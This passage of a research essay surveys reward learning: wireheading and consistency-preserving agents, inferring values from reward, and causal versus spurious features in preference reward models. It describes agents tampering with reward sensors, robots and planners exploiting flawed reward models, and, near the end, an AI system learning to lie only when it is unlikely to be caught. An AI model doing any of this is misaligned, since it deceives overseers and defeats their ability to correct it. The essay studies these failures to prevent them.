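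It is also unclear what would make one value of θ the true one. De Font-Reaulx says he is not committed to objective values, because he defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. But the convergence result requires a true value, θ*, for Kurt's signals to be accurate about on average, and there is no such value if there is no fact about which acts are holy. De Font-Reaulx treats the accuracy of such beliefs as a further question.

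### Value reinforcement learning

De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of the kind he describes would not wirehead, because doing so would mean deliberately misleading itself about its goal. Everitt and Hutter (2016) show with an earlier formal model, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, that treating reward as evidence is not enough to guarantee this. Their agent does not know the true utility function and infers it from reward. It takes one action, which leads to a state s. A human or a program judges that state by the true utility function and sends a reward. The agent sees only r, the reading on its sensor, and its action may have altered the sensor.

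The agent starts with a probability C(u) for each possible utility function u. When it sees reward r in state s, it rules out every function that would have given that state a different score. It chooses actions by their expected utility, using the beliefs that it will have after the reward arrives:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

B stands for the agent's predictions about states and sensor readings, and the sum runs over all states, rewards and utility functions. This agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser, so it will hold its sensor at the maximum if it can. Every utility function consistent with a reading of r gives the state a score of r, so the expected utility of the state is r.

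Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program whose sensor can read −1, 0 or 1. The program can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores losing as 1. Both functions score the neutral position as 0. If the program loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, only the second function fits the reading, so the program will then be certain that losing is worth 1. Since the neutral position is worth 0, it chooses to lose.

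Their solution restricts the agent to *consistency-preserving* actions. An action is allowed only if two probabilities match for every state it might lead to and every possible reward: the probability that the sensor will show that reward, and the probability, given the agent's current beliefs about utility, that the state deserves it. If the program loses with its sensor fixed at 1, it is certain to see a reward of 1, but the probability that losing deserves 1 is only 1/3, so the constraint forbids this. If it loses without tampering with the sensor, both probabilities are 1/3 and the action is allowed. But the expected utility of losing is (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

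The constraint ensures that the agent's later beliefs about utility equal its present ones on average. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't choose an action because of what that action will make it believe. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk there should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. You would be deceiving yourself if you held a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

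In a small simulation with 20 states, ten possible utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3, the ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent accurately inferred the probability of each utility function, and under most settings the constraint limited it to states in which the sensor gave the true reward.

The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the agent's predictions about reward to match its beliefs about utility whenever the sensor is accurate. To arrange this, the designers need at least a few situations in which they are sure the sensor is accurate; two were enough in the simulation. A utility function that scores the sensor reading itself would be consistent with any reward, and an agent that believed this function was correct would have an incentive to tamper with the sensor. Removing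 the incentive to tamper does not prevent accidents or interference by other people.

The unconstrained agent wireheads because it treats every sensor reading as accurate. An agent that knew how its actions distorted the signal could correct for the distortion, and de Font-Reaulx's condition that the agent's model be correct must cover this knowledge. Everitt and Hutter considered building such an agent but feared that designers would rarely be able to specify the distortions. Their constraint, one of several proposed for learners that can influence what they learn, does not require that knowledge.

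### The escamoles example

People often have some of the knowledge that this agent lacks. They know roughly what a drug does, or that hunger makes food taste better, and they can take it into account when they consider what they want. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, propose that people learn about their own values in this way, with reward as the evidence. They note that people sometimes say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that a long pursuit was more a social script than a value of their own. People who say this are treating their values as something they can be mistaken about. Without reward, it is unclear what the evidence for such a mistake could be, because facts about the world don't seem to settle what anyone should want.

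One example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner tries it, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. She then learns that she is eating ant larvae, pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers her opinion. Next she hears that escamoles are very healthy. This produces no reward, but she already values health, so her opinion rises again. Finally, she reflects that people have an inborn aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which would explain her disgust even if she had no real objection to the dish. She therefore gives the disgust less weight.

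Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. When either of two causes could have produced an effect, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. Suppose the diner assigns a probability of 0.3 to her values being opposed to the dish and 0.5 to her having an inborn aversion to insects, treats the two as independent, and feels disgust exactly when at least one is true. The probability of no disgust is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the probability of disgust is 0.65. Once she feels it, the probability that her values oppose the dish rises to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46. Then she discovers that rice shaped like larvae, to which she has no objection, disgusts her just as much, and concludes that she has the aversion. The aversion would have produced the disgust whatever her values were, so the disgust is no longer evidence about them, and the probability that they oppose the dish returns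 to 0.3.

| What the diner knows | Probability that her values oppose the dish | Probability that she has an inborn aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| The dish disgusts her | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| The dish disgusts her, and she has the aversion | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In the original example, the diner only partly reverses her change of opinion. This makes sense if the aversion is less reliable than the table assumes. If opposed values always cause disgust but the aversion causes it only 80% of the time, the disgust raises the probability of opposed values to 0.52, and learning of the aversion lowers it to 0.35.

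The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes from the start that the aversion is not one of her values. A man who feels pleasure when he hurts people, and avoids hurting them, can attribute the pleasure to an inborn quirk and conclude that it is no evidence that he values cruelty. Another man could dismiss his own sympathy in the same way, since people probably have inborn circuits for that too. In both cases, explaining away the feeling only returns the man to what he believed before he had it. This reasoning can show that a feeling has another sufficient cause, but not which causes count as his values.

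### Values as a compression of reward

If the diner's values are neither her feelings nor her choices, it is also unclear what her beliefs are about. In a second post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare values to an object that exists only on a television screen. A viewer can recognise the object from one scene to the next, discover a scratch on it, and predict that the scratch will still be there later. The object is real to the extent that it helps summarise what the screen shows. Likewise, they hold that a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly describes the reward signals in her brain. They acknowledge that this is an empirical claim and could be false, but offer no data on it.

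The same idea gives a way to tell changed values from changed beliefs about values. Suppose a man goes to a party every week for 200 weeks and records whether he enjoys it. He enjoys 90 of the first 100 parties and 10 of the last 100. As a plain list of yeses and noes, the record takes 200 bits. Saying that he enjoys half of all parties does not shorten it. If we say instead that he usually liked parties for the first 100 weeks and usually disliked them afterwards, the list takes only about 94 bits, plus about 8 for the date of the change and a few more for the two rates. This total is well under 200 bits, so by this criterion his values changed.

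Now suppose that the parties moved to a noisy bar after the hundredth week. If the record includes the venue, we can describe his reactions just as well by saying that he has always liked conversation, and we no longer need the 8 bits for the date. His values stayed the same when his circumstances changed. Wentworth and Lorell treat the rats that came to like salt in the same way: if a constant concern for the body's balance best summarizes the rewards, the rats valued that balance all along. Whether we conclude that someone's values changed therefore depends on what else the record contains, and two observers with different information may disagree.

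The criterion is weaker when a person's past rewards contain no relevant evidence. Wentworth and Lorell describe someone who believes he values power even if getting it hurts others somewhat, until he has the chance to get it that way and feels unexpectedly squeamish. They say that his values stayed the same and his knowledge of them improved, because he would have felt squeamish at any earlier time. But he may never have faced such a situation before, in which case his earlier rewards can't confirm this. One constant set of values is shorter to describe than two, so the criterion favours discovery over change whenever there is no evidence either way.

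One critic of the first post thinks this gets such cases wrong. The critic argues that a woman who likes escamoles the first time she eats them has learned what they are like to eat, and that it is pointless to ask whether she always liked them. Someone who gives up a teenage ideal has changed, just as wine changes in a barrel. Wentworth and Lorell can partly accept this. They count the effects of ageing and pregnancy as real changes in values, because the body then produces different rewards over a long period. They also call values fictional, in the sense that no object outside the rewards corresponds to them. If so, "she always valued this" is a convenient summary rather than a finding about her past, and a machine should not treat it as a finding.

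The two posts are also hard to reconcile. The inborn aversion to insects predictably produces disgust, so it belongs in any compact description of the diner's rewards. It therefore looks like one of her values by the second post's criterion, but the first post treats it as the alternative to her values. Wentworth and Lorell need a reason to count only some sources of reward as values, and compression does not provide one.

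Compressing the reward stream might also leave out some values, such as any that survive in a lapsed believer's habit of choosing between meat and dairy. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, explains that such habits can last because revising one's categories whenever one's values change would take a lot of effort, which might be wasted if the old values returned. If she is right that these categories are part of what people value, even a perfect summary of the reward stream would be an incomplete account of their values.

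### Which rewards to discount

If half of a television screen turns solid blue, a viewer concludes that the set is broken, not that half of the object on screen has become a blue square. Wentworth and Lorell think people reason the same way about a drug rush. People know that drugs commonly disturb the reward signal, so they don't conclude that their values have suddenly changed. This explanation is convincing for many drugs, because we know independently how they work. If a substance produces the same rush in people who care about very different things, the rush is poor evidence of what any of them care about.

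Other cases are harder. A woman who loves singing falls ill, and singing feels meaningless to her. She could say that the illness has disrupted her rewards, or that what she values is singing while healthy. The critic who raised this case argues that both descriptions fit all of her rewards, so no further evidence could decide between them. He makes the same point about the philosopher Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, a thought experiment in which a person can spend her life in pleasant and perfectly convincing illusions. The idea horrifies some people, because they care about the world and not just about how it seems to them. Others would enter the machine if they could forget having done so. Without an agreed account of what counts as corruption, neither group can show that the other has misread its own rewards. According to Everitt and Hutter, a reward maximiser would enter the machine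 and an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

Wentworth and Lorell reply that we often can't determine hidden quantities completely. In a simple statistical model of a gas, for example, the temperature remains slightly uncertain even if we know the velocity of every particle, but it is still useful. Two people with similar rewards could reach different conclusions about their values because they started with different assumptions.

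The temperature comparison shows that some uncertainty doesn't undermine the idea of values, but it understates the problem. With a million velocity measurements, the uncertainty about the temperature is only about 0.14%, and it shrinks as measurements are added. In the experience machine, the two interpretations imply opposite choices about whether to enter, and more data from ordinary life would not bring them closer, because the problem is identifiability rather than sample size.

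Byrnes, whose theory of social drives appeared earlier, raises a psychological objection in a comment on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. He points out that some drug users say the drug is wonderful and do not regard it as a disturbance. He separates how good the drug seems to a person from how good it seems to her to be someone who pursues it. If being that kind of person seems bad to her, perhaps for social reasons, she describes the craving as an intrusion, whereas if it seems good, she says that she wants the drug. On this view, whether she calls a reward "hacked" depends partly on what she finds attractive in herself, so it is not a neutral judgement about evidence. People can also switch between these descriptions. Someone whose allergy pill makes him sleepy may resist the sleepiness for a while as an effect of the pill, and then decide that he wants to go to bed.

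Wentworth and Lorell answer that their account allows for this, because a person's model of the world includes herself, so she can assign one value to the drug and another to being someone who takes it. That reply is fair, but it adds another reward to explain. If a woman disowns her craving because her friends would disapprove, the approval she expects may be just as poor a guide to her values as the craving. A machine that learns from her should therefore treat "that wasn't the real me" as further evidence with its own causes.

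People can also change the rewards they are supposed to learn their values from. One reader of the second post imagined someone who loses all her reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. She would probably use what she remembers of her values to restore her old pleasures and dislikes. Her values would then determine her rewards, so the rewards could not be independent evidence of her values. Wentworth and Lorell compare her to an engineer who rebuilds a lost database from temporary copies. The database is still the normal source of the information, even if the engineer once has to restore it from the copies.

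But such occasions may not be unusual. As the reader noted, people sometimes try to make the things they value more rewarding. Someone who has decided that exercise is good for her may save her favourite music for the gym and so come to enjoy exercise. Other people also make the things they value more rewarding for us. Another reader pointed out that a child whose friends admire hard work may learn to feel good about duty, while the same child might have learned to enjoy insight from parents who love puzzles. Reward can still be evidence, but it is partly evidence of earlier beliefs and of other people's influence. If we counted each enjoyable trip to the gym as new support for the decision to go, we would be counting the original belief many times.

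These objections do not refute the basic idea that reward is evidence about values. A person can learn something about her values from a reward, and can learn less from it once she knows that it would have occurred whatever she valued. This requires neither a fixed set of values nor a complete theory of what values are. The stronger claims, that her beliefs will converge on her true values or that compression determines what those are, depend on assumptions that reward alone cannot support. A machine is in a worse position than the diner because it cannot feel her disgust. It sees her push the plate away and has to work out whether she is disgusted or merely full before it can use the disgust as evidence about her values.

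## Causal features and features that only correlate with reward

A machine that sees a diner push her plate away can record the dish, the hour, the music and the other people at the table, but only some of these affected her reaction. A *causal feature* is a property of a situation such that changing it alone would change the reward. A *spurious feature* correlates with the reward in the data but does not cause it. As long as the two keep appearing together, as tea and company did in the robot's log, a reward model can predict people's choices equally well from either. The distinction matters once a machine acts on those predictions, because it then seeks out the situations with the highest predicted reward, and many of these are unlike anything in the data.

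### Accurate reward models that lead to bad behaviour

A learned reward function can predict preferences accurately on new test data and still produce a robot that scores poorly on the true reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this *reward misidentification* and made the first systematic study of it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used simulated robots because a simulation comes with a true reward function to check the learned one against. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

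The training data came from a skilled robot, with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. This produced 324 recordings for each task, with performance ranging from expert to very poor. A program compared all 52,326 pairs of these recordings and picked the one with more true reward from each pair. A neural network then learned a reward function from these choices by the Bradley-Terry method. One robot then trained for a million steps on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

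| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

These failures came from the learned reward function, not from poor training of the robots. In all three tasks, the failing robot scored higher on the learned reward than the successful one did. In Feeding, the failing robot scored 277 on the learned reward and the successful one scored 124, but their true rewards were −27 and 129.

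In the Feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. In most of the recordings, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, and the network learned a simpler rule, under which reward keeps rising as the spoon moves in that direction. As the spoon moves from 10 cm in front of the mouth to 5 cm, and then to the mouth, both rules give the same increase at each step. If the spoon continues to a point 20 cm behind the mouth, the true reward falls to what it would be 20 cm in front, but the learned reward keeps rising. A robot that maximises the learned reward therefore moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

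The network used a causal feature, the position of the spoon, but learned the wrong rule for it, and the data contained too few cases that would have exposed the error. In Reacher, the error involved a spurious feature, joint speed. Joint speed correlated weakly with high reward in the recordings, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed. The robot folded its arm and spun far faster than in any of the recordings, and at those speeds the small bonus added up to a large reward.

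More data helped in some tasks but not in others. Increasing the dataset from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate in Feeding from 6% to 60%, but in Itch Scratching only from 0% to 1%. In another task, the true reward for a simulated running animal depends almost entirely on forward speed, and there the larger datasets did yield a roughly correct reward function. Simple rewards seem to be much easier to recover than rewards that combine several conditions.

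### Distractors, noise and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues then changed one aspect of the set-up at a time. Removing distractors, which are measurements such as joint angles that have no effect on the true reward, greatly improved performance on Reacher. The robot's performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors the network received. Removing them did not help on Feeding, because the main error there involved a causal feature.

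Tien and colleagues simulated a rater who sometimes chose the worse recording, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes people do. The rater mislabelled only about 3% of the pairs and test accuracy stayed high, but the robots' performance collapsed. One reward function with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. They also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one, on a scale where 0 means full agreement. A developer who checked only the situations in the training data would have chosen the worse reward function, because there the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true one than the reward learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). It was further away in the situations that the robots went on to seek out (0.164 against 0.130).

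Hiding causal features did even more damage. In a version of Feeding where the learned reward had produced 97.3% success, removing all information about the food cut success to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon accurately to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so information about the food wasn't necessary for the feeding itself. It was necessary for learning what the preferences were about.

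In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and does not press too hard. The network failed to work this out even though it received every measurement it needed. Performance rose sharply when its inputs included a ready-made signal for "scratched".

### Asking about the robot's own behaviour

In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues collected preferences about the strange situations that a robot had begun to seek out, but the robot's performance remained poor even though test error was very low throughout. In each of the 50 rounds, they took ten recordings of the latest robot, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and trained both the reward function and the robot further.

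*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) reports more success with a different way of asking for preferences. In some of its tasks, a simulated agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a perfect sign of success. A reward model may therefore reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. The paper's algorithm picks the recording that should reduce its uncertainty most and places it in a complete ranking, which yields a comparison with every recording already ranked.

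In the simplest task, agents trained this way scored an average of 18.1, against 12.9 for agents trained by the standard method with the same number of questions. Agents trained with a common form of active querying, which picks informative pairs but builds no ranking, scored 7.3. Every method did badly in one of the six tasks. The statistical evidence is modest because each method had five training runs, and Chen and colleagues warn that a ranking built this way may be sensitive to mistaken answers.

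A robot that plans its movements can exploit a reward model without any further training. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied a planner that starts from a policy copied from demonstrations, generates 256 variations on what that policy would do next, and gives more weight to those that a learned reward model scores highly. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, without seeing the true ranking, and agreed with it in 97.6% of the pairs they felt able to decide. A reward model was then trained on these judgements. When the planner favoured high-scoring plans only mildly, the drawer opened in all 20 runs. When it concentrated on the top-scoring plans, the drawer stayed shut in all 20, although the copied policy alone opened it 10 times out of 10.

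Their explanation takes the form of an inequality:

| true gain − predicted gain | ≤ σ × s

σ measures how much the reward model's error varies across the planner's proposals, and s measures how far the planner is from weighting them equally. If the planner divides its weight equally among the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1). Using the best 64 of 256 plans gives s = √3, or about 1.7. Using only the best plan gives s = √255, or about 16, so the same error can do roughly nine times as much damage. Accuracy on held-out pairs does not measure σ, because those pairs are not the planner's proposals.

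Of the fixes that Bakshi and Bose tried, labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most. It worked better than a similar idea did for Tien and colleagues, but the tasks and methods differ too much to show why. Bakshi and Bose also used 100 ranked pairs of proposals to decide how hard the planner should search. With this rule, the planner kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return on two tasks, which is safe but no better than leaving out the reward model. They point out that the rule cannot detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

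### When do preferences identify causes?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's framework gives conditions under which such failures would not occur. It treats each prompt with its two answers like a medical treatment and the person's choice like the outcome. The learner's task is to predict what people would choose if shown a pair they have never seen. It can estimate this directly from the recorded choices if the three assumptions described earlier hold: faithfully recorded choices (*consistency*), no hidden confounders, and overlap.

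For text, overlap in the literal sense is hopeless. It would require every possible pair of answers to turn up with some probability, whereas any dataset contains a minute fraction of them and usually shows each to one person. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add *latent sufficiency*, the assumption that a limited set of features captures everything about a prompt and an answer that affects the reward. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of those features, and

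E[L(x, y, y′)] = E[L | z(x), z(x, y), z(x, y′)].

The left side is the average choice L that people would make if shown prompt x with answers y and y′. The right side is the average choice in the record among pairs with the same features z. The learner can thus predict whether people would prefer a brief, accurate answer about tax to a long, vague one by using recorded choices between brief, accurate answers and long, vague ones to similar questions.

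The formula must include the prompt's features because the effect of an answer's features can depend on them. For example, a summary should be more concise than a short story. The formula also fails if the features leave out a cause, as happened when the Feeding robot could not see the food. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and weaker ones may be enough if the learner has data from several different environments.

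Even when the conditions hold in principle, a finite dataset may still give poor results. In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and chatbot answers with scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction-following and other qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label pairs of answers. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the answers' differences on the two qualities had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They trained the reward models on only the text and the labels.

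On new pairs with the same correlation as in training, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at a correlation of 0 to 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 62.0%, 59.7% and then 57.8% as the training correlation rose (guessing would give 50%). Truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback collection, so correlated qualities are normal in such data.

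Pairs in which the same answer wins on both qualities don't show how much each quality counts. Suppose an answer is 2 points more truthful than its rival but follows instructions 1 point less well. With the correct weights, the difference in their total scores is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, so the answer loses. With equal weights, it would win by 0.5. Only pairs that conflict in this way can correct the weights. If the scores follow a normal distribution, such pairs make up half of all pairs when the two qualities are uncorrelated, but only about 14% when their correlation is 0.9. They are also harder to judge, since accuracy on them was nearly 5 points lower even without any correlation in training. The correlation itself caused a drop of 6.7 points.

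### A confounder that no architecture could remove

The same paper's other experiment concerns people who write their own prompts. Someone testing whether a chatbot is helpful asks it for help and judges the answers by their helpfulness, while someone testing whether it is harmless tries to provoke it and judges the answers by their harmlessness. The person's aim is a confounder because it affects both what they ask and what they approve of.

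Anthropic's dataset of human preferences has this structure, with one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Other researchers had added artificial labels that judge each part by the other part's standard. By mixing the original and artificial labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the share of training examples in which the type of prompt matched the rater's aim from 50%, where there is no confounding, to 100%, as in the original data.

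They compared three designs, all of which received the rater's aim as a label. The first was a single network with the aim as an extra input. The second used a shared network to turn the text into a list of numbers, and a separate "head" for each aim to compute the reward from those numbers. The third, the *adversarial* model, added a network trained to predict the rater's aim from the shared numbers, while the shared network was trained to make that prediction fail. If the added network cannot predict the aim, the shared numbers no longer reveal the type of prompt, and the heads cannot use it as a shortcut.

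Accuracy on pairs where the prompt did not match the aim was as follows:

| Matching prompts in training | Single network | Separate heads | Separate heads and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model helped most when the confounding was strong but incomplete. With no mismatched examples, it did slightly worse than the simplest model, and none of the three did much better than guessing. Ordinary testing would have hidden this, because the adversarial model's accuracy on matching pairs rose from 66.3% in the unconfounded data to 68.4% in the fully confounded data.

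A company usually doesn't know what a user was trying to achieve, so the experiment is easier for the learner than real data collection in that respect. It also involves only two aims, whereas raters can also disagree for many unrecorded reasons.

### Editing answers to isolate a cause

One remedy for correlated features is to create examples in which they vary separately. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CROME that does this. A large language model is first asked which qualities make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse on one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. The original and edited answers form a new training pair, with the better one marked as preferred.

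Such edits are never perfectly clean. An answer that becomes clearer may also become longer, and a reward model could learn from the pair that length is good. CROME therefore reuses the pair under a question that has nothing to do with either answer. Neither answer is now any use, but one is still longer, and the training label declares a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards and σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability for that difference, the loss for a tie is

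−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss on a tied pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training therefore penalises any preference for the longer answer when its content is irrelevant. A network could avoid this penalty by learning to recognise irrelevant answers and still reward length in relevant ones. In practice, models trained with tied pairs were more robust than models trained on the edits alone.

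The main test was RewardBench. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes each item as an instruction with a better and a worse response, and the score as the share of items in which the better response gets the higher reward. With one mid-sized base model, CROME scored 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The gains were largest on safety, where CROME scored 87.1% and RRM scored 74.7%. But on the difficult chat questions, CROME scored lower than RRM in three of the six combinations of base model and training method, by up to 3.3 points.

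Two further results bear more directly on spurious features. On a benchmark that rewords items without changing their meaning, CROME ranked answers more accurately than RRM for 21 of 23 kinds of change, though it had not trained on any of them. Srivastava and colleagues also had reward models pick the best of several answers, a process that can exploit the models' errors much as a planner does. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred CROME's pick 45% of the time and the ordinary model's pick 22% of the time, with ties in the rest. CROME's advantage grew with the number of answers.

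Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal qualities and grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious ones. A learner could therefore cope with thousands of irrelevant features that nobody had listed. But the theorem requires edits that change one cause and leave the others unchanged, and it assumes that causal features never produce spurious ones. That assumption fails when making an answer clearer also makes it longer, which is why the method needs the tied pairs.

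*DynaCF* (2026) changes surface cues by fixed rules, such as simple substitutions, instead of letting a language model rewrite text freely. It also checks that the numbers in mathematical answers stay the same. Fixed rules make the edits more predictable, but they can change only the surface cues that somebody thought of.

### Splitting the representation

*CausalRM*, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), changes the network and leaves the data alone. In an ordinary reward model, a language model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, from which the reward is computed. CausalRM divides this information into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part only. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can carry. An adversary is trained to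 predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the network is trained to make those predictions fail. A decoder has to reconstruct the original numbers from both parts together, which prevents the network from meeting the other requirements by discarding all the information.

On math problems from datasets outside the training distribution, CausalRM picked the better answer 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. In dialogue, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. A chatbot trained on CausalRM's rewards solved 89.6% of the new math problems, compared with 83.1% for one trained on the standard model's rewards and 88.5% for the best rival method.

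Yang and colleagues also planted a spurious feature. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When they spread the phrase evenly over the test answers, the standard model was 11.4 points less accurate than a standard model trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points.

This result is impressive, but the training objective doesn't explain it. The objective doesn't refer to causes; it only encourages the model to put whatever predicts people's choices in the part that determines the reward and remove it from the other part. The planted phrase predicted those choices very well. If the insertions were independent, it appeared in just one of the two answers in 68% of training pairs, and that answer was preferred in 94% of those pairs. The objective therefore favored putting the phrase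 in the part that determines the reward. The limit on information may have kept it out in this case, but that gives little assurance that other spurious features would be kept out.

### Asking people for their reasons

The most promising newer method obtains information that choices alone do not contain. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training comparison, the person chooses a large red box over a small blue one. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by rewarding redness, but it would then wrongly pick a small red box over a large blue one.

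Here each person adds a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model that stays fixed during training converts the reason into a direction ψ in a space of many dimensions, and a trainable network converts the robot's behaviour into a point φ in the same space. The method splits φ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

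Training makes the part along the reason account for the person's choice. The stricter version of the method also pushes the two options towards equal reward on everything else. Suppose a person chooses a large red box at (3, 2) over a small blue one at (1, 0), where the first axis is size and the second is colour, and gives size as the reason. The boxes differ by 2 on both axes, so an ordinary model could use either to explain the choice. With the reason, only the difference in size counts, so a large blue box at (3, 0) would beat a small red one at (1, 2).

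When the experimenters swapped the colours, reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the other methods, and on new tasks robots performed up to twice as well. What the network learns about "avoids collisions" in one task can carry over to another because the same reasons recur in different tasks.

The stated reason doesn't completely remove the ambiguity, because the network still has to learn what "large" looks like. If every large object in its training data were red, it could place red objects in the direction of "large" and still satisfy every part of the training objective. Reasons help because other tasks may include large objects that aren't red, or red objects that aren't large. People can also be wrong about their reasons, or give the one that sounds best.

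### Who supplies the list of causes?

A person or a model has to decide which features count as causal. In the robot simulations, the designers knew because the true reward function was in the code. CROME relies on a language model to list the qualities that matter. When a weaker language model did this, CROME's advantage over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. A bad list can be worse than having none. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), an AI judge with 4 billion parameters scored 51.3% on a successor to RewardBench when it used criteria written by a model, and 56.5% without them.

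Learning the list of causal features from data is difficult because features that only correlate with reward can also predict it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that without labels for at least some features, a learner may settle on spurious ones, and that leaving out a single real cause biases the estimates for the others. Fokoué (2026) argues in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can generalise to every new environment without causal assumptions from outside the data. He offers a theorem that predictors using only causal features succeed in every environment, while those using spurious features fail in at least one. But the proof defines a spurious feature as one whose relation to the outcome changes between environments, so the result follows almost directly from the definition and does not help to identify the causal features.

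*RewardExplainer* (2026) compares answers that a reward model scored high and low, and proposes explanations for the difference without relying on a list made in advance. It tests each explanation by editing answers in both directions to see whether the score changes. This is a causal test of the reward model, not of people. It can show that the model rewards length, but not whether people care about length, which determines whether rewarding it is a bias.

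The word "spurious" is also ambiguous. Suppose raters give longer answers higher marks because length looks like effort. Changing the length alone would then change the rating, so length would be a causal feature of the reward signal. Srivastava and colleagues would still call it spurious, because they assume a true reward that depends only on qualities such as accuracy. They may well be right that people don't value length for its own sake, but this is a judgement about people's values, and it enters through the list before training begins. The diner with the plate of insect larvae faced the same problem in deciding whether her disgust was one of her values.

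To that extent, the method assumes part of its answer, though researchers can check some of what it assumes. If accuracy is on a list of features that matter to people, a researcher can vary accuracy alone and see whether people's choices change. This test cannot distinguish features that reflect people's values from features that exploit their weaknesses, because both can change their choices. To tell them apart, the learner needs other evidence, such as the reasons people give for their choices or what they choose after they have had time to check an answer.

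### When two features never come apart

The difficulty is sharpest with the penalty for lying in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, which applies only when someone catches the lie. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 statements, 100 of which are lies, and its overseers catch and penalize 60 of the lies. The rule "lies bring a penalty" wrongly predicts a penalty for the other 40 lies, while the rule "getting caught in a lie brings a penalty" fits every case. More data of the same kind would only strengthen the case for the second rule, which the overseers did not intend.

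Better detection doesn't remove the problem. If the overseers catch all 100 lies, both rules fit the data perfectly, as redness and size did for the boxes. Telling the rules apart would take an undetected lie that still brought a penalty. The robot that brought its owner tea could produce its missing combinations by staying or leaving, but this combination is impossible because nobody can penalize a lie they don't know about.

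The overseers can narrow the gap by planting questions whose answers they secretly know. They would then penalise some lies that looked safe, so the system could not learn to lie only when detection seemed unlikely, at least as long as it couldn't recognise the planted questions. However, they would still be penalising only the lies they caught.

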